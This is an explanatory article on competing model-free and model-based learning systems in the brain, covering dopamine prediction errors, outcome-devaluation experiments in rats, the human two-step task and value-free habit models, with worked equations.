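# Competing learning systems in the brain and multi-agent models of the mind

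## Learning from reward in brains and machines

Animals, people and some computer programs learn from reward, coming to repeat actions that have led to it. Many neuroscientists think that a mammal's brain has more than one system for this kind of learning, and that the systems sometimes favour different actions. Some theories in psychiatry, economics and philosophy go further and describe a single mind as a collection of smaller agents, which may compete or bargain. In both lines of work, it is unclear what has acted when the parts of a mind favour different actions and the body performs only one.

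In *The Pull of the Past*, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011) gave 98 people at a campus cinema boxes of popcorn that was either an hour or seven days old. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after the participants watched 15 minutes of film trailers. On a seven-point scale of liking, the stale popcorn averaged 2.6 and the fresh 3.5. People who seldom ate popcorn at the cinema left far more of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. People with a strong habit of eating it there disliked the stale popcorn just as much, but ate about 63% of the box whether it was stale or fresh. A separate group with the same strong habit ate less of the stale popcorn than the fresh when they watched music videos in a meeting room.

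The statistical evidence for this is weak. Even in the cinema, the strong-habit eaters ate less when the popcorn was stale, by an estimated 10 percentage points, though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The test for an interaction between habit, setting and freshness was only just significant (p = 0.043). But Drummond and Niv, in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, describe a well-known similar pattern in rats. After long training, rats kept pressing a lever even though experimenters had since put them off the food it delivered, while rats with only a few training sessions pressed less. The effect of long training is much harder to find in people. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, count three failed attempts to reproduce the best-known laboratory demonstration.

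Someone who rates the popcorn poorly on a questionnaire because she dislikes it, but still eats more than half the box, is in mild conflict with herself. Did she eat it, or did some part of her brain do it against her wishes? Making progress on that question requires a way to describe what the parts of a brain learn and do. The usual one comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a program can learn from reward which actions to take.

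### States, rewards and values

A *state* is the situation the learner is in, such as a rat standing at a lever. An *action* is something it can do there. A *reward* is a number for how good the immediate result is. This number depends on the animal as well as on what it receives. Water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty subject (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for each state. The learner's problem is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run.

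That last phrase is where the difficulty lies, because an action may pay off only many steps later. Hence the idea of *value*, which is the total reward a learner can expect from a state onwards. Reward and value easily come apart. Walking up to a food tray earns a rat nothing in itself, yet the tray is a valuable place to be. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. In the standard form, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a fixed fraction γ (gamma), so that

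$$V = \text{expected value of } \left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right)$$

where $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ the reward one step later, and so on. With γ at 0.9, a pellet worth 10 now is worth 9 at one step's distance and 8.1 at two. The fixed fraction keeps the mathematics simple; it is not a finding about how people or rats weigh delay.

A learner that wanted to check such a prediction directly would have to wait for all the future rewards to come in, and remember meanwhile which estimates to correct. There is a way round this, which Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, set out for biologists. If the values are right, the value of the present state must equal the reward received now plus the discounted value of the state that comes next. Any mismatch is a *prediction error*, and the learner can compute it one step later:

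$$\delta = r + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{present state})$$

The learner then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new evidence, by adding the error times a learning rate.

Suppose a rat's brain holds a value of 5 for standing at the lever and 10 for standing at the food tray. The rat presses the lever, gets nothing for the press itself, and goes to the tray. With γ at 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4. With a learning rate of 0.25, the value of the lever rises by 1, to 6. The next press gives an error of 3 and raises the value to 6.75. The value approaches 9, where the error reaches zero and learning stops. The same arithmetic works for the value of an action in a state.

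Using the finished number takes little computation, because the animal only has to look it up. But the 9 doesn't record that food was the reason for it, so if the food goes bad, the number stays at 9 until the rat encounters new prediction errors. Drummond and Niv stress that this happens because the method stores only a single total, with no breakdown that would let the animal correct one component.

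### Dopamine as a prediction error

The equation came from engineering, and recordings from dopamine neurons brought it into neuroscience. These cells release the chemical messenger dopamine and lie in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Schultz and colleagues reviewed experiments in which a monkey learned to touch a lever when a light came on, and received a drop of juice for doing so. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light came on instead, and the juice no longer changed their firing. When the monkey made a mistake and no juice came, firing dropped below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

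If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, an unexpected drop gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned, the light moves it from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. The juice is then fully predicted, so its error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. As the equation predicts, the firing rises in the first two cases, doesn't change in the third and falls in the fourth. The fall is perhaps the most informative result, because it came more than a second after the light with no other event to trigger it. Some part of the monkey's brain must have been tracking when the juice should come.

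The match between dopamine activity and the prediction-error equation is only a correlation. A later causal test used a phenomenon called blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts food, and the experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound because the light leaves no prediction error to learn from. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe how Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in this situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue. Briefly silencing the neurons had the opposite effect, similar to that of a disappointing outcome.

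There is strong evidence that dopamine can act as a teaching signal, but the claim that it carries only errors about reward is in doubt. Only 55 to 80% of the neurons in the original recordings showed this pattern, and Dudhabhate and Costa report that it now seems clearest in one pathway, from the ventral tegmental area to the nucleus accumbens in the lower part of the striatum. Dopamine release can also ramp up as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, though a small change to the model accounts for that. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is harder to explain. Dopamine release also tracked prediction errors while rats learned relations between cues that had no value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the reward-only account to be either heavily revised or abandoned. If one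 chemical signal trains both stored values and knowledge of which events follow which, we can't infer the number of learners in a brain from the number of teaching signals.

### The striatum and the prefrontal cortex

Dopamine neurons send their fibres to many places, but the striatum and the prefrontal cortex matter most here. The striatum lies deep beneath the cortex in each hemisphere and receives most of the input to the basal ganglia, a group of structures that help select actions. The prefrontal cortex is the front part of the brain's outer layer, behind the forehead.

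Neal and colleagues roughly assign habits to the basal ganglia and goal-directed action to other areas, often in prefrontal cortex. That is a fair first approximation, but Drummond and Niv describe two parallel loops, each running from cortex to striatum to thalamus (a relay station in the middle of the brain) and back to cortex. The habit loop goes through the outer part of the upper striatum, which corresponds to the putamen in people. The loop for deliberate action goes through the inner part, which corresponds to the caudate nucleus, and a prefrontal area. According to Dolan and Dayan, lesions in rats support this account. Damage to the outer part keeps behaviour flexible even after long training, and damage to the inner part makes habits appear early. Because both loops include cortex and striatum, the anatomy does not fit the popular picture of a primitive striatum opposed to a rational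 prefrontal cortex.

Researchers have had some doubts about the prefrontal half of this account. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) called the evidence for it "rather more flimsy" than the evidence for the basal ganglia. By 2013, Dolan and Dayan could cite human brain scans in which activity in part of the prefrontal cortex fell for an action once participants had eaten their fill of the food it earned. They also warned that researchers disagreed about which human region matches one of the rat areas most important for habits.

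### Learning and control

The brain has several ways of learning, but this does not by itself show that it has several things that act, because learning rules, learners and controllers are different. A *learning rule* is a formula for changing a stored quantity, such as the update that took the lever from 5 to 6. A *learner* is a subsystem that holds such quantities and applies a rule to them. A *controller* is a subsystem that evaluates actions and can determine which one the animal takes.

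The number of learners need not match the number of controllers. Daw and colleagues discuss a widely used design, the actor-critic system, in which a "critic" learns how much reward to expect from each state and an "actor" learns which action to choose there. Theorists have placed the critic in the lower striatum and the actor in the upper, with the same dopamine error training both. Only the actor is a controller, since the critic never chooses actions. Learning can also go on for a long time without showing in behaviour. In experiments from the first half of the twentieth century, rats that had explored a maze without reward later found their way to food in it faster than rats new to the maze. They had learned the layout, but this made no visible difference until there was food to find. Conversely, a programmer can freeze a trained program's stored values, and the program will go on choosing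 actions without learning anything more.

### Different methods and different goals

Where a brain does contain two controllers, their disagreements can come from either of two sources.

Two learning systems may seek the same reward by different methods. One looks up a stored value for an action, while the other works out what the action will lead to and how good that outcome is now. Daw and colleagues say explicitly that their two controllers estimate the same quantities in different ways. Drummond and Niv give the example of someone who has just moved house and, while driving and deep in conversation with a friend, takes the turning for the old address. The driver does this because an estimate is out of date, not because any part of them wants to live at the old address. This kind of conflict is fundamentally about facts, and enough experience of the new route will end it.

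The controllers may instead seek different rewards. For example, one subsystem might learn only from food and another only from safety, in an animal whose food lies in the open. Even if both predicted outcomes perfectly, they would favour different actions, so more experience would not resolve the conflict. Something has to set how much risk a given amount of food justifies, or one subsystem will override the other.

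A stored response and the pursuit of a goal can look the same from outside, as the popcorn study shows. The usual reading is that the cinema triggers a stored response, regardless of how the popcorn tastes that day. *On How Definitions of Habits Can Complicate Habit Research* suggests that regular popcorn eaters may instead want a complete evening at the cinema, which for them includes popcorn, so it makes sense to put up with a stale box. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* argues more broadly that people like popcorn for its smell and its crunch and because it fills the time, so an experimenter who spoils one of these attractions leaves the other reasons for eating it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues raise a similar worry about laboratory studies that use food, where a participant who has eaten enough may keep earning snacks to have later.

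The meeting-room result fits both readings, since a meeting room offers neither the old cues nor an evening at the cinema. In a second experiment by Neal and colleagues, everyone sat in a cinema, but some participants had to eat with the hand they did not normally use. Among those who switched hands, the strong-habit eaters ate less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh. Switching hands should disrupt a habitual movement but not a wish for the full cinema experience, so the result favours the reading about method. It is not conclusive, because eating with the wrong hand may also spoil the experience a little or draw attention to the taste.

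Both readings leave open who ate the popcorn. As a working definition, an agent is something that selects actions because of its goals and the outcomes it expects. Computer scientists often use the word more loosely, calling a program an agent even if it only monitors a robot's battery and sends requests to the rest of the machine. Under the stricter definition, there are three possible answers. The agent might be a part of the person, such as the controller that determined the action. It might be the whole person, whose parts are no more agents than her hands are. Or neither the person nor any of her parts might select actions in this sense, and "agent" would then be a convenient label for the process.

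## Model-free and model-based control

A part of the brain can choose an action for its expected outcome only if it represents outcomes in some form. Neuroscientists most often attribute two controllers to mammals, and only one of them represents outcomes. A *model-free controller* stores a learned value for each action without representing what the action leads to. A *model-based controller* works out an action's value from a learned model of its consequences, meaning knowledge of what tends to follow what. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) identified the model-free controller with habits and the model-based one with deliberate, goal-directed action. Many later studies start from that pairing.

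### The two equations

Write $Q(s,a)$ for the value of action $a$ in state $s$. The model-free controller uses the same prediction-error update as before, now applied to actions:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action taken there, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The rule is called SARSA, after its five inputs: state, action, reward, state, action. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* applies it, without the discount γ, to people's choices. The 2005 model by Daw and colleagues has a variant that uses the highest-valued next action in place of the one taken. Both versions store only the total reward expected from each action in each state.

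The model-based controller stores two other kinds of information. One is $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The other is $R(s)$, how good it is to end up in state $s$. For tasks where reward comes only at the end, Daw and colleagues define the value of an action as

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and the value of a final state as $R(s)$. In words, the controller takes each state that might come next, finds the value of the best action available there, multiplies it by the probability of reaching that state, and adds up the results. If a lever delivers food on 80% of presses and the food is worth 1, a press is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

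The controller can learn $T$ without reward, just by observing which states follow which actions. This would explain how rats that explored a maze without food could use what they had learned once food was put in it.

Model-based control requires a lot of computation. The value of each next state depends on the states after it, so the controller has to search a branching tree of possible futures. With two actions at every step and two possible results of each action, the tree has 4 branches after one step and 1,024 after five. The controller can reduce this work by stopping the search partway and using stored values for the rest. Drummond and Niv compare this to chess, where even experts in the middle of a game look only a few moves ahead and then rely on their sense of which positions are good.

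### The lever and the food magazine

Daw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a standard task for hungry rats. A rat presses a lever, which drops a food pellet into a recess in the wall called the magazine, and then has to put its head into the magazine to get the pellet. In their simplified version, a rat that goes to the magazine before pressing the lever, or presses again instead of collecting the pellet, gets nothing. The pellet is worth 1 and there is no discounting.

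The model-based controller works backward from the final outcome. After a press, entering the magazine always leads to the pellet, so it is worth 1, and pressing again is worth 0. The first press leads to the state where the rat can choose between these two actions, so its value is the higher of their values, which is 1.

The stored values reach the same numbers more slowly. Suppose they all begin at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial, the press brings no reward and leads to a state where every stored value is still 0, so the error is 0 and the lever's value does not change. The pellet then produces an error of 1, which raises the value of entering the magazine to 0.5. On the second trial, the press produces an error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the lever's value rises to 0.25. It reaches 0.5 after the third trial and approaches 1 over many more. The pellet's effect travels back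 only one action per trial. A model-based controller that had learned the whole sequence on the first trial could value the lever at 1 straight away.

After training, both controllers value the lever at 1, and a rat using either would press it. Suppose an experimenter then lets the rat eat some pellets away from the lever and injects it with a drug that makes it ill. The worth of the pellet, $R$, falls from 1 to 0. The model-based controller now values entering the magazine at 1 × 0 = 0, and so values the lever at 0 too, although the rat has not touched the lever since. The model-free controller's stored value for the lever is still 1, because no press has produced a prediction error.

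One more press would not change the lever's stored value either. If the rat pressed the lever again and received the pellets it now dislikes, the press would give an error of 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, because the stored value of entering the magazine would also still be 1. The pellet would then give an error of −1 and cut the value of entering the magazine to 0.5. The lever's value would start to fall only on the second press, to 0.75.

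### Outcome devaluation in rats

*Outcome devaluation* tests for this difference. Experimenters first train a rat to press a lever for food. They then make the food less attractive, either by pairing it with illness or by letting the rat eat its fill. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any food, so that it can't learn anything new about the food's value. Because any rat will gradually stop pressing when no food comes, the experimenters compare its presses with those for a food they have not devalued.

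In this test, a reduction in pressing is evidence of model-based control, even if the rat doesn't stop completely. In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where β sets how consistently the simulated rat takes the better action. If β is 2 and the two available actions are worth 1 and 0, the rat takes the better one 88% of the time. If both are worth 0 because the rat no longer wants the food, it takes each half the time, so even a purely model-based rat would keep pressing fairly often.

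In a 1982 experiment by C. D. Adams, which Daw and colleagues cite, rats lost their sensitivity to devaluation with long training. Rats trained for 100 rewarded presses pressed less after devaluation, while rats trained for 500 pressed as much as rats whose reward had not been devalued.

In a later experiment, cited by Drummond and Niv and by Dolan and Dayan, each rat received both amounts of training. The rats worked in two boxes that differed in size and wall colour. The lever in one box earned food pellets, and the lever in the other earned a sugar solution. Each rat earned about 500 rewards in one box and 50 in the other. At the end of training, rats with undamaged brains pressed the heavily trained lever 15.0 times a minute and the lightly trained one 8.9 times. The experimenters then gave them free access to one of the two rewards for an hour before testing both levers. The rats pressed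 the lightly trained lever less after filling up on the reward it earned than after filling up on the other reward. Which reward they had eaten made no reliable difference to how much they pressed the heavily trained lever.

Only ten rats had undamaged brains, and the difference between the levers was significant only at the 5% level. But the design avoids a problem with comparing groups, which is that long training might change how hungry or active a rat is in general, because the same rat was flexible at one lever and inflexible at the other, minutes apart.

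Researchers still use much the same test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with their heads held still pressed a lever for a flavoured liquid food. After limited training, they pressed less if they had spent 45 minutes drinking that flavour than if they had drunk a different one. They drank similar amounts on both days, so fullness did not cause the difference.

Rats that can press a lever for one food or pull a chain for another remain sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Drummond and Niv offer two possible reasons. Because the rats divide their practice between two actions, each stored value gets fewer updates. And if the two stored values are about equal, they do not determine which action to take, whereas a model of the outcomes might. The rats in the two-box experiment also learned two actions for two rewards, and pressing one of the levers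 still became a habit. However, each box had only one lever, so those rats never had to choose between the two.

Distance from the reward also seems to matter. In overtrained rats that press the lever regardless of the food's value, devaluation still reduces visits to the food magazine. Daw and colleagues call this evidence less persuasive than the rest, because in the experiment they chart, the effect was significant only when they pooled intact rats with rats that had brain lesions. The rats may also approach the magazine simply because they associate it with food. This is Pavlovian learning, which does not require knowing that the approach produces the food.

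That objection applies less to a chain that a rat must pull. Drummond and Niv describe an experiment by Balleine and colleagues in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. After a meal, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. The model by Daw and colleagues uses either the model-based estimate or the stored model-free value, whichever is more certain. A model-based controller has to look two steps ahead to value the lever but only one to value the chain. If each step adds some error, the stored value may be more reliable for the lever but not for the chain.

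Dolan and Dayan describe a companion to the devaluation test, in which experimenters change the effect of the action instead of the value of the outcome. After a rat has learned to press for food, the experimenters begin to supply the food equally often whether or not it presses. The model-based value of pressing is then no higher than that of doing nothing, so a rat under goal-directed control presses less. Experimenters use both tests to look for knowledge of what the action produces and a current desire for it.

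These experiments show that rats only sometimes act on the current value of an outcome. A single system could produce this result by changing its method with practice, so researchers turned to brain lesions to test whether different parts of the brain are responsible.

### Lesions that abolish each pattern

In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) trained rats to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, where a press earns sugar only after a certain time has passed since the last reward. Pressing faster therefore earns hardly any more, and this kind of training readily produces habits. Some rats had damage to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, and the others had "sham" surgery, in which the surgeon operates without destroying the target area. In *From habits to actions*,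 an earlier report on this work, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2002) found that sham rats pressed at similar rates whether or not the sugar had become aversive to them, while rats with lesions pressed less if it had. The rats with lesions had learned in training that the lever earned sugar, and without a working dorsolateral striatum, that knowledge controlled their pressing.

Cutting off dopamine to the same region has a similar effect. According to Daw and colleagues, rats treated this way learn the task more or less normally, but their pressing remains sensitive to devaluation however long they train. This is the expected result if dopamine prediction errors build up the stored values there.

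In the two-box experiment, lesions of the prelimbic and infralimbic areas, which are neighbours in prefrontal cortex, had opposite effects. The ten rats with prelimbic lesions pressed just as much for a reward they had eaten their fill of, even on the lever that had earned them only 50 rewards. The seven with infralimbic lesions pressed less for that reward on both levers, including the one that had earned them 500.

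The experimenters checked two simpler explanations. The rats with prelimbic lesions learned to press as quickly as the others and reached similar rates, so they had no general difficulty with learning or movement. When offered both rewards after the test, they turned down the one they had just filled up on and ate the other. They no longer wanted the rejected food and could still press or refrain from pressing, but they seem not to have known which lever produced which food.

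The prelimbic and infralimbic lesions had opposite effects, a pattern neuroscientists call a *double dissociation*. It suggests two systems that can work separately, each of which can control the animal's behaviour when the other is damaged. One system could explain the effect of the prelimbic lesions alone. Sensitivity to devaluation takes more computation than repeating a trained response, so perhaps any serious damage abolishes the harder behaviour and leaves the easier one. The infralimbic lesions count against that explanation because they left overtrained rats more flexible than healthy ones.

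Overtrained rats provide further evidence. Daw and colleagues note that disabling the infralimbic cortex after a habit has formed makes these rats sensitive to devaluation again. The rats must therefore have retained their knowledge of what the lever produced, even while it had no visible effect on their pressing. Evidently a controller can keep what it has learned after it stops controlling behavior.

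The function of each damaged area is harder to establish. The infralimbic cortex is not part of the classic habit circuit, and some researchers have suggested that it helps settle the competition between the controllers. Damage there might therefore restore flexibility by destroying either a habit or whatever allows the habit to prevail. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the prelimbic cortex prevents goal-directed control if it occurs before training but not after, so the area seems necessary for learning what an action produces but not for using that knowledge later. Damage to several other regions, including parts of the amygdala and the insular cortex, also abolishes sensitivity to devaluation, so the model-based controller, if there is one, extends over a wide network.

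### The two-step task

Experimenters can't make lesions in healthy people, and devaluation gives only one or two chances to test whether a person is using an outdated value. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a game in which the values keep changing slightly, so that each choice is a small test of this.

Seventeen adults played 201 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round, they first chose between two options marked with Tibetan characters, which meant nothing to them. That choice led to one of two screens of different colours, where they chose between two more options. The second choice sometimes won money. One of the first options led to one coloured screen 70% of the time (the *common* transition) and to the other 30% of the time (the *rare* transition). For the other option, the probabilities were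 reversed. These percentages never changed, but each second-stage option's chance of paying drifted slowly between 25% and 75%, so the players had to keep learning. The researchers had told them that each first option usually led to a particular screen, but not which one.

Rounds with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose the first options are A and B, the screens are pink and blue, and A usually leads to pink. A player starts the round valuing both first options and the best option on each screen at 0.5. The player chooses A, lands on blue, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, the win raises the value of the blue option to 0.6.

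A model-based controller uses the win to raise its estimate of the value of blue, which B is more likely to reach than A. Option A is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the controller favours switching to B, even though A led to the win. In the simplest model-free version, the win directly reinforces the choice that came before it. The stored value of A rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and B stays at 0.5, so this controller favours A again.

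Without a win, the predictions are reversed, and after a common transition the two controllers agree:

| Previous round | Model-free control | Model-based control |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Repeat first choice | Repeat first choice |
| Common transition, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, win | Repeat first choice | Switch |
| Rare transition, no win | Switch | Repeat first choice |

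A purely model-free player would be more likely to repeat a choice after any win. A purely model-based player's response to a win would depend on the kind of transition that preceded it. These are tendencies, since a player's choices also depend on earlier rounds and on chance.

The players showed both patterns. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice overall (p < 0.00000001), and the effect of winning also depended on whether the transition was common or rare (p < 0.00005). The overall effect of winning was clear in 14 of the 17 players, its dependence on the transition in 10, and both in 7.

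To measure the mixture, Daw and colleagues fitted a model in which each player runs both controllers and adds up their values:

$$Q = w\,Q_{\text{model-based}} + (1 - w)\,Q_{\text{model-free}}$$

The median $w$ was 0.39, which gives 39% of the weight to the model-based values and 61% to the model-free ones. For the middle half of the players, $w$ ranged from 0.29 to 0.59. The mixture explained the choices better than either controller alone.

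The example with A and B slightly simplified the model-free part of this account. In the SARSA rule, the value of the first choice depends on the stored value of whatever comes next, so a win would affect it only in later rounds. The fitted model also lets the win reinforce the first choice directly, through an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions that lets a later error correct earlier choices. A parameter λ sets the balance between the two effects, from 0 for only the indirect one to 1 for only the direct one. The median was 0.57, so the players' choices showed signs of both.

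The 39% is not a general measure of how much people plan. The model held $w$ constant for each player throughout the game, so it can't easily distinguish a player who blends two values on every round from one who alternates between planning and repeating. The game also gave players little reason to plan. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, by Kool, Cushman and Gershman, reports simulations of the original task in which players who were more model-based won no more than model-free ones.

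Earlier studies had linked activity in the lower part of the striatum to model-free prediction errors, but the brain scans fitted better when the researchers included model-based predictions too. Players whose choices were more model-based also tended to have signals that were more model-based. If a separate model-free learner had produced this activity, it should have reflected only the stored values, even in players whose choices showed planning. The result is surprising because a model-based controller needs to learn from errors in predicting the next state and has no obvious use for errors in predicting reward.

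Daw and colleagues suggest that model-based predictions may help to train the stored values. A person could then act on the results of earlier planning without planning again. The scans cannot establish this because they measure changes in blood oxygen, which in the striatum may reflect signals arriving from the cortex as well as dopamine. But the idea fits the lesion evidence, since two controllers that can each work alone after damage to the other may still exchange information in a healthy brain.

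## How many learning systems the brain has

If planning helps to train the stored values, the two controllers are less separate than their equations suggest, and it is harder to justify calling them two systems rather than two parts of one. Researchers distinguish systems by whether they carry out different computations, depend on different tissue, learn from different teaching signals or can work without each other. These criteria need not agree. For example, a person's two kidneys are separate organs that can each work alone, but they do the same job, so they count as two systems by tissue but one by function.

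### The original pair against the criteria

The two controllers differ most clearly in computation, since one looks up a value and the other derives it. But Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, point out that each consists of many smaller operations, some of which the two may share. Both have to assign a value to a slice of apple that takes hunger into account, and both have to divide the world into states before they can learn about it. Whichever controller supplies the values, a further process has to choose between the actions, and it may sometimes try a lower-valued option to learn more about it. A drug that makes people's choices less model-based may therefore have weakened their knowledge of the transitions, their memory for the goal or the search itself, so the result does not show that the drug acted on a "model-based system".

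The rat lesions are the best evidence that the controllers depend on different tissue, but recordings from single neurons show a less clear division. Miranda, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning across prefrontal cortex*, trained two macaques on a version of the two-step task and recorded from 661 neurons in four regions. They found neurons that carried the model-based value of a first-stage option, but not its model-free value, in all four regions, whereas the simplest reading of the classic account predicts model-based values in the prefrontal cortex and the caudate, and model-free values in the putamen. These neurons made up 30% of those recorded in the anterior cingulate cortex (a prefrontal area near the midline), 19% in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, 23% in the caudate and 24% in the putamen, against 10% expected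 by chance. Another 18% of anterior cingulate neurons carried both values, compared with 4 to 8% in the other regions and 1% expected by chance.

The regions did differ in other respects. After a rare transition, the caudate's coding of the chosen and unchosen options swapped, which suggests that it uses knowledge of the transitions. In both parts of the striatum, but not in the cortex, firing rose with the current reward and fell with the previous one, much like a dopamine prediction error. The monkeys' long training on the task may have made both their choices and their striatum more model-based than usual. A reviewer of the paper by Miranda and colleagues noted that the recordings cannot show which of these signals drives behaviour.

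A model-based controller learns from *state prediction errors*, teaching signals that occur when an unexpected screen comes up, whether or not it brings a reward. Ding, Cockburn and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly*, scanned 179 people playing a variant of the two-step task. Those who showed no sign of planning also had impaired state prediction errors in two areas of cortex, so they may have had trouble learning the transitions. That favours two teaching signals. However, the preprint of the same study reports that errors in the lower striatum, where the model-free signal is usually found, fitted model-based computation better, while errors in the middle of the caudate fitted the model-free equation better. In rats, Costa and colleagues recorded errors about neutral cues in the same two regions as errors about reward. One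 of these regions was the inner part of the upper striatum, which is in the loop for deliberate action.

The remaining test is whether each system can work alone. In people, the closest substitute for a lesion is withholding the information that a planner needs. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* reports an experiment in which 21 participants knew that their first choice affected what came next, but not whether the colour or the shape of the option mattered. Reward made them more likely to repeat a choice (p < 0.0001), and the kind of transition made no detectable difference to this effect (p = 0.74). A process that repeats rewarded choices can evidently run without a usable model of the task, though it may not be the model-free controller.

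### Mistaken models in the two-step task

A person can also plan with a wrong model. Feher da Silva and Hare (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that more detailed instructions removed most or all of the simple model-free influence on people's choices. They came to the question by accident. In a post about the work, they recall that players in an earlier version of their task showed negative effects of reward, which neither controller predicts. They concluded that those players had misunderstood the game.

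They rewrote the instructions as a story that gave a reason for the rare transitions, with magic carpets in one version and spaceships in another. A 2018 poster, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, reports that across 45 players the median weight on model-based values was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, compared with 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 players in a later study by Kool and colleagues.

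Simulations show how a planner that misunderstands the task could appear partly model-free. In one, a purely model-based player learned from rewards at a rate of 0.8 after a common transition but only 0.2 after a rare one, perhaps because rare events seemed like flukes. Suppose this player chooses between options A and B again, with every value at 0.5. If A leads to pink as usual and is rewarded, the value of pink rises to 0.9, which makes A worth 0.78 and B worth 0.62. If A leads to blue and is rewarded, the value of blue rises only to 0.6, which makes A worth 0.53 and B worth 0.57. A win therefore favours repeating A by 0.16 in the first case and switching to B by 0.04 in the second. Averaged over the two cases, winning makes the player more likely to repeat its choice. This registers as model-free influence in the standard analysis, although the player stores no value for A.

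Some evidence suggests that real players are confused in similar ways. In the spaceship version, different opening displays could have the same meaning. A model-free learner should attach a reward to the display it saw, so the reward should have less effect when the next display looks different. But when two displays had the same meaning, the effect was about the same whether or not they looked alike, as if the players were reasoning about the story, even if badly.

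Another laboratory did not replicate this finding. It gave the magic-carpet instructions to 59 people and still found the usual mixture of model-based and model-free behavior. Excluding everyone who had failed a comprehension question made little difference. Some model-free influence may therefore remain in people who understand the game, but its size is uncertain because a mistaken model of the game can inflate the estimate, and the standard analysis cannot separate the two effects.

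People may also know how a task works without using that knowledge to choose. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found signs of such knowledge in how people moved a computer mouse. A model-free learner can also look like a planner if its states include recent events. For example, if it treats "I have just won on blue" as a state, it will learn with enough practice that choosing B in that state tends to win. It will then switch to B after a rare win, as a planner would, but it will do so by looking up a stored number. Collins and Cockburn describe several such errors, in which model-free learning is mistaken for planning or the reverse.

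### Overtraining in people

Long training is the standard way to produce a habit in rats. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried this with people in five experiments and failed each time. A later preregistered study run jointly by four laboratories found no statistical evidence that the amount of training mattered. Some earlier evidence for human habits is also doubtful. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports extra tests of people whose behaviour had seemed habitual on a widely used task. The tests repeatedly showed that the participants' knowledge of the outcomes could have guided their responses.

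People may well have habits despite these failures. A few laboratory sessions give them far less practice than years of cinema visits, and people who know they are in an experiment may pay more attention to what they do. But the failures do count against equating habits with the model-free influence in the two-step task. That influence appears within a single session in most players, whereas Collins and Cockburn note that robust habits are hard to produce at all. Studies of individual differences have also struggled to link the two measures, although people who are more sensitive to devaluation do tend to be more model-based in the task.

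A person may keep working for a devalued reward because their planning has failed. To plan correctly, they have to remember that the goal has changed, search the right model and then act on the result. If any of these steps fails, they will carry on as before, even without a second controller.

### Habits that store no values

A habit might be no more than a tendency to repeat what one has usually done in a situation. In *Habits without values* (2019), Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig proposed a model of this kind. Write $H(s,a)$ for the strength of the habit of taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each choice,

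$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\,\big(c - H(s,a)\big)$$

where $c$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for every other action. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten presses in a row bring the habit of pressing from 0 to 0.65, and fifty bring it to 0.99.

The equation for a value-free habit does not include reward, so spoiling the food leaves the habit unchanged. The model-free account predicts the same result in a standard devaluation test. Afterwards, each press that brings a disappointing result lowers the stored value in the model-free account, but strengthens a value-free habit, which weakens only when the animal does something else.

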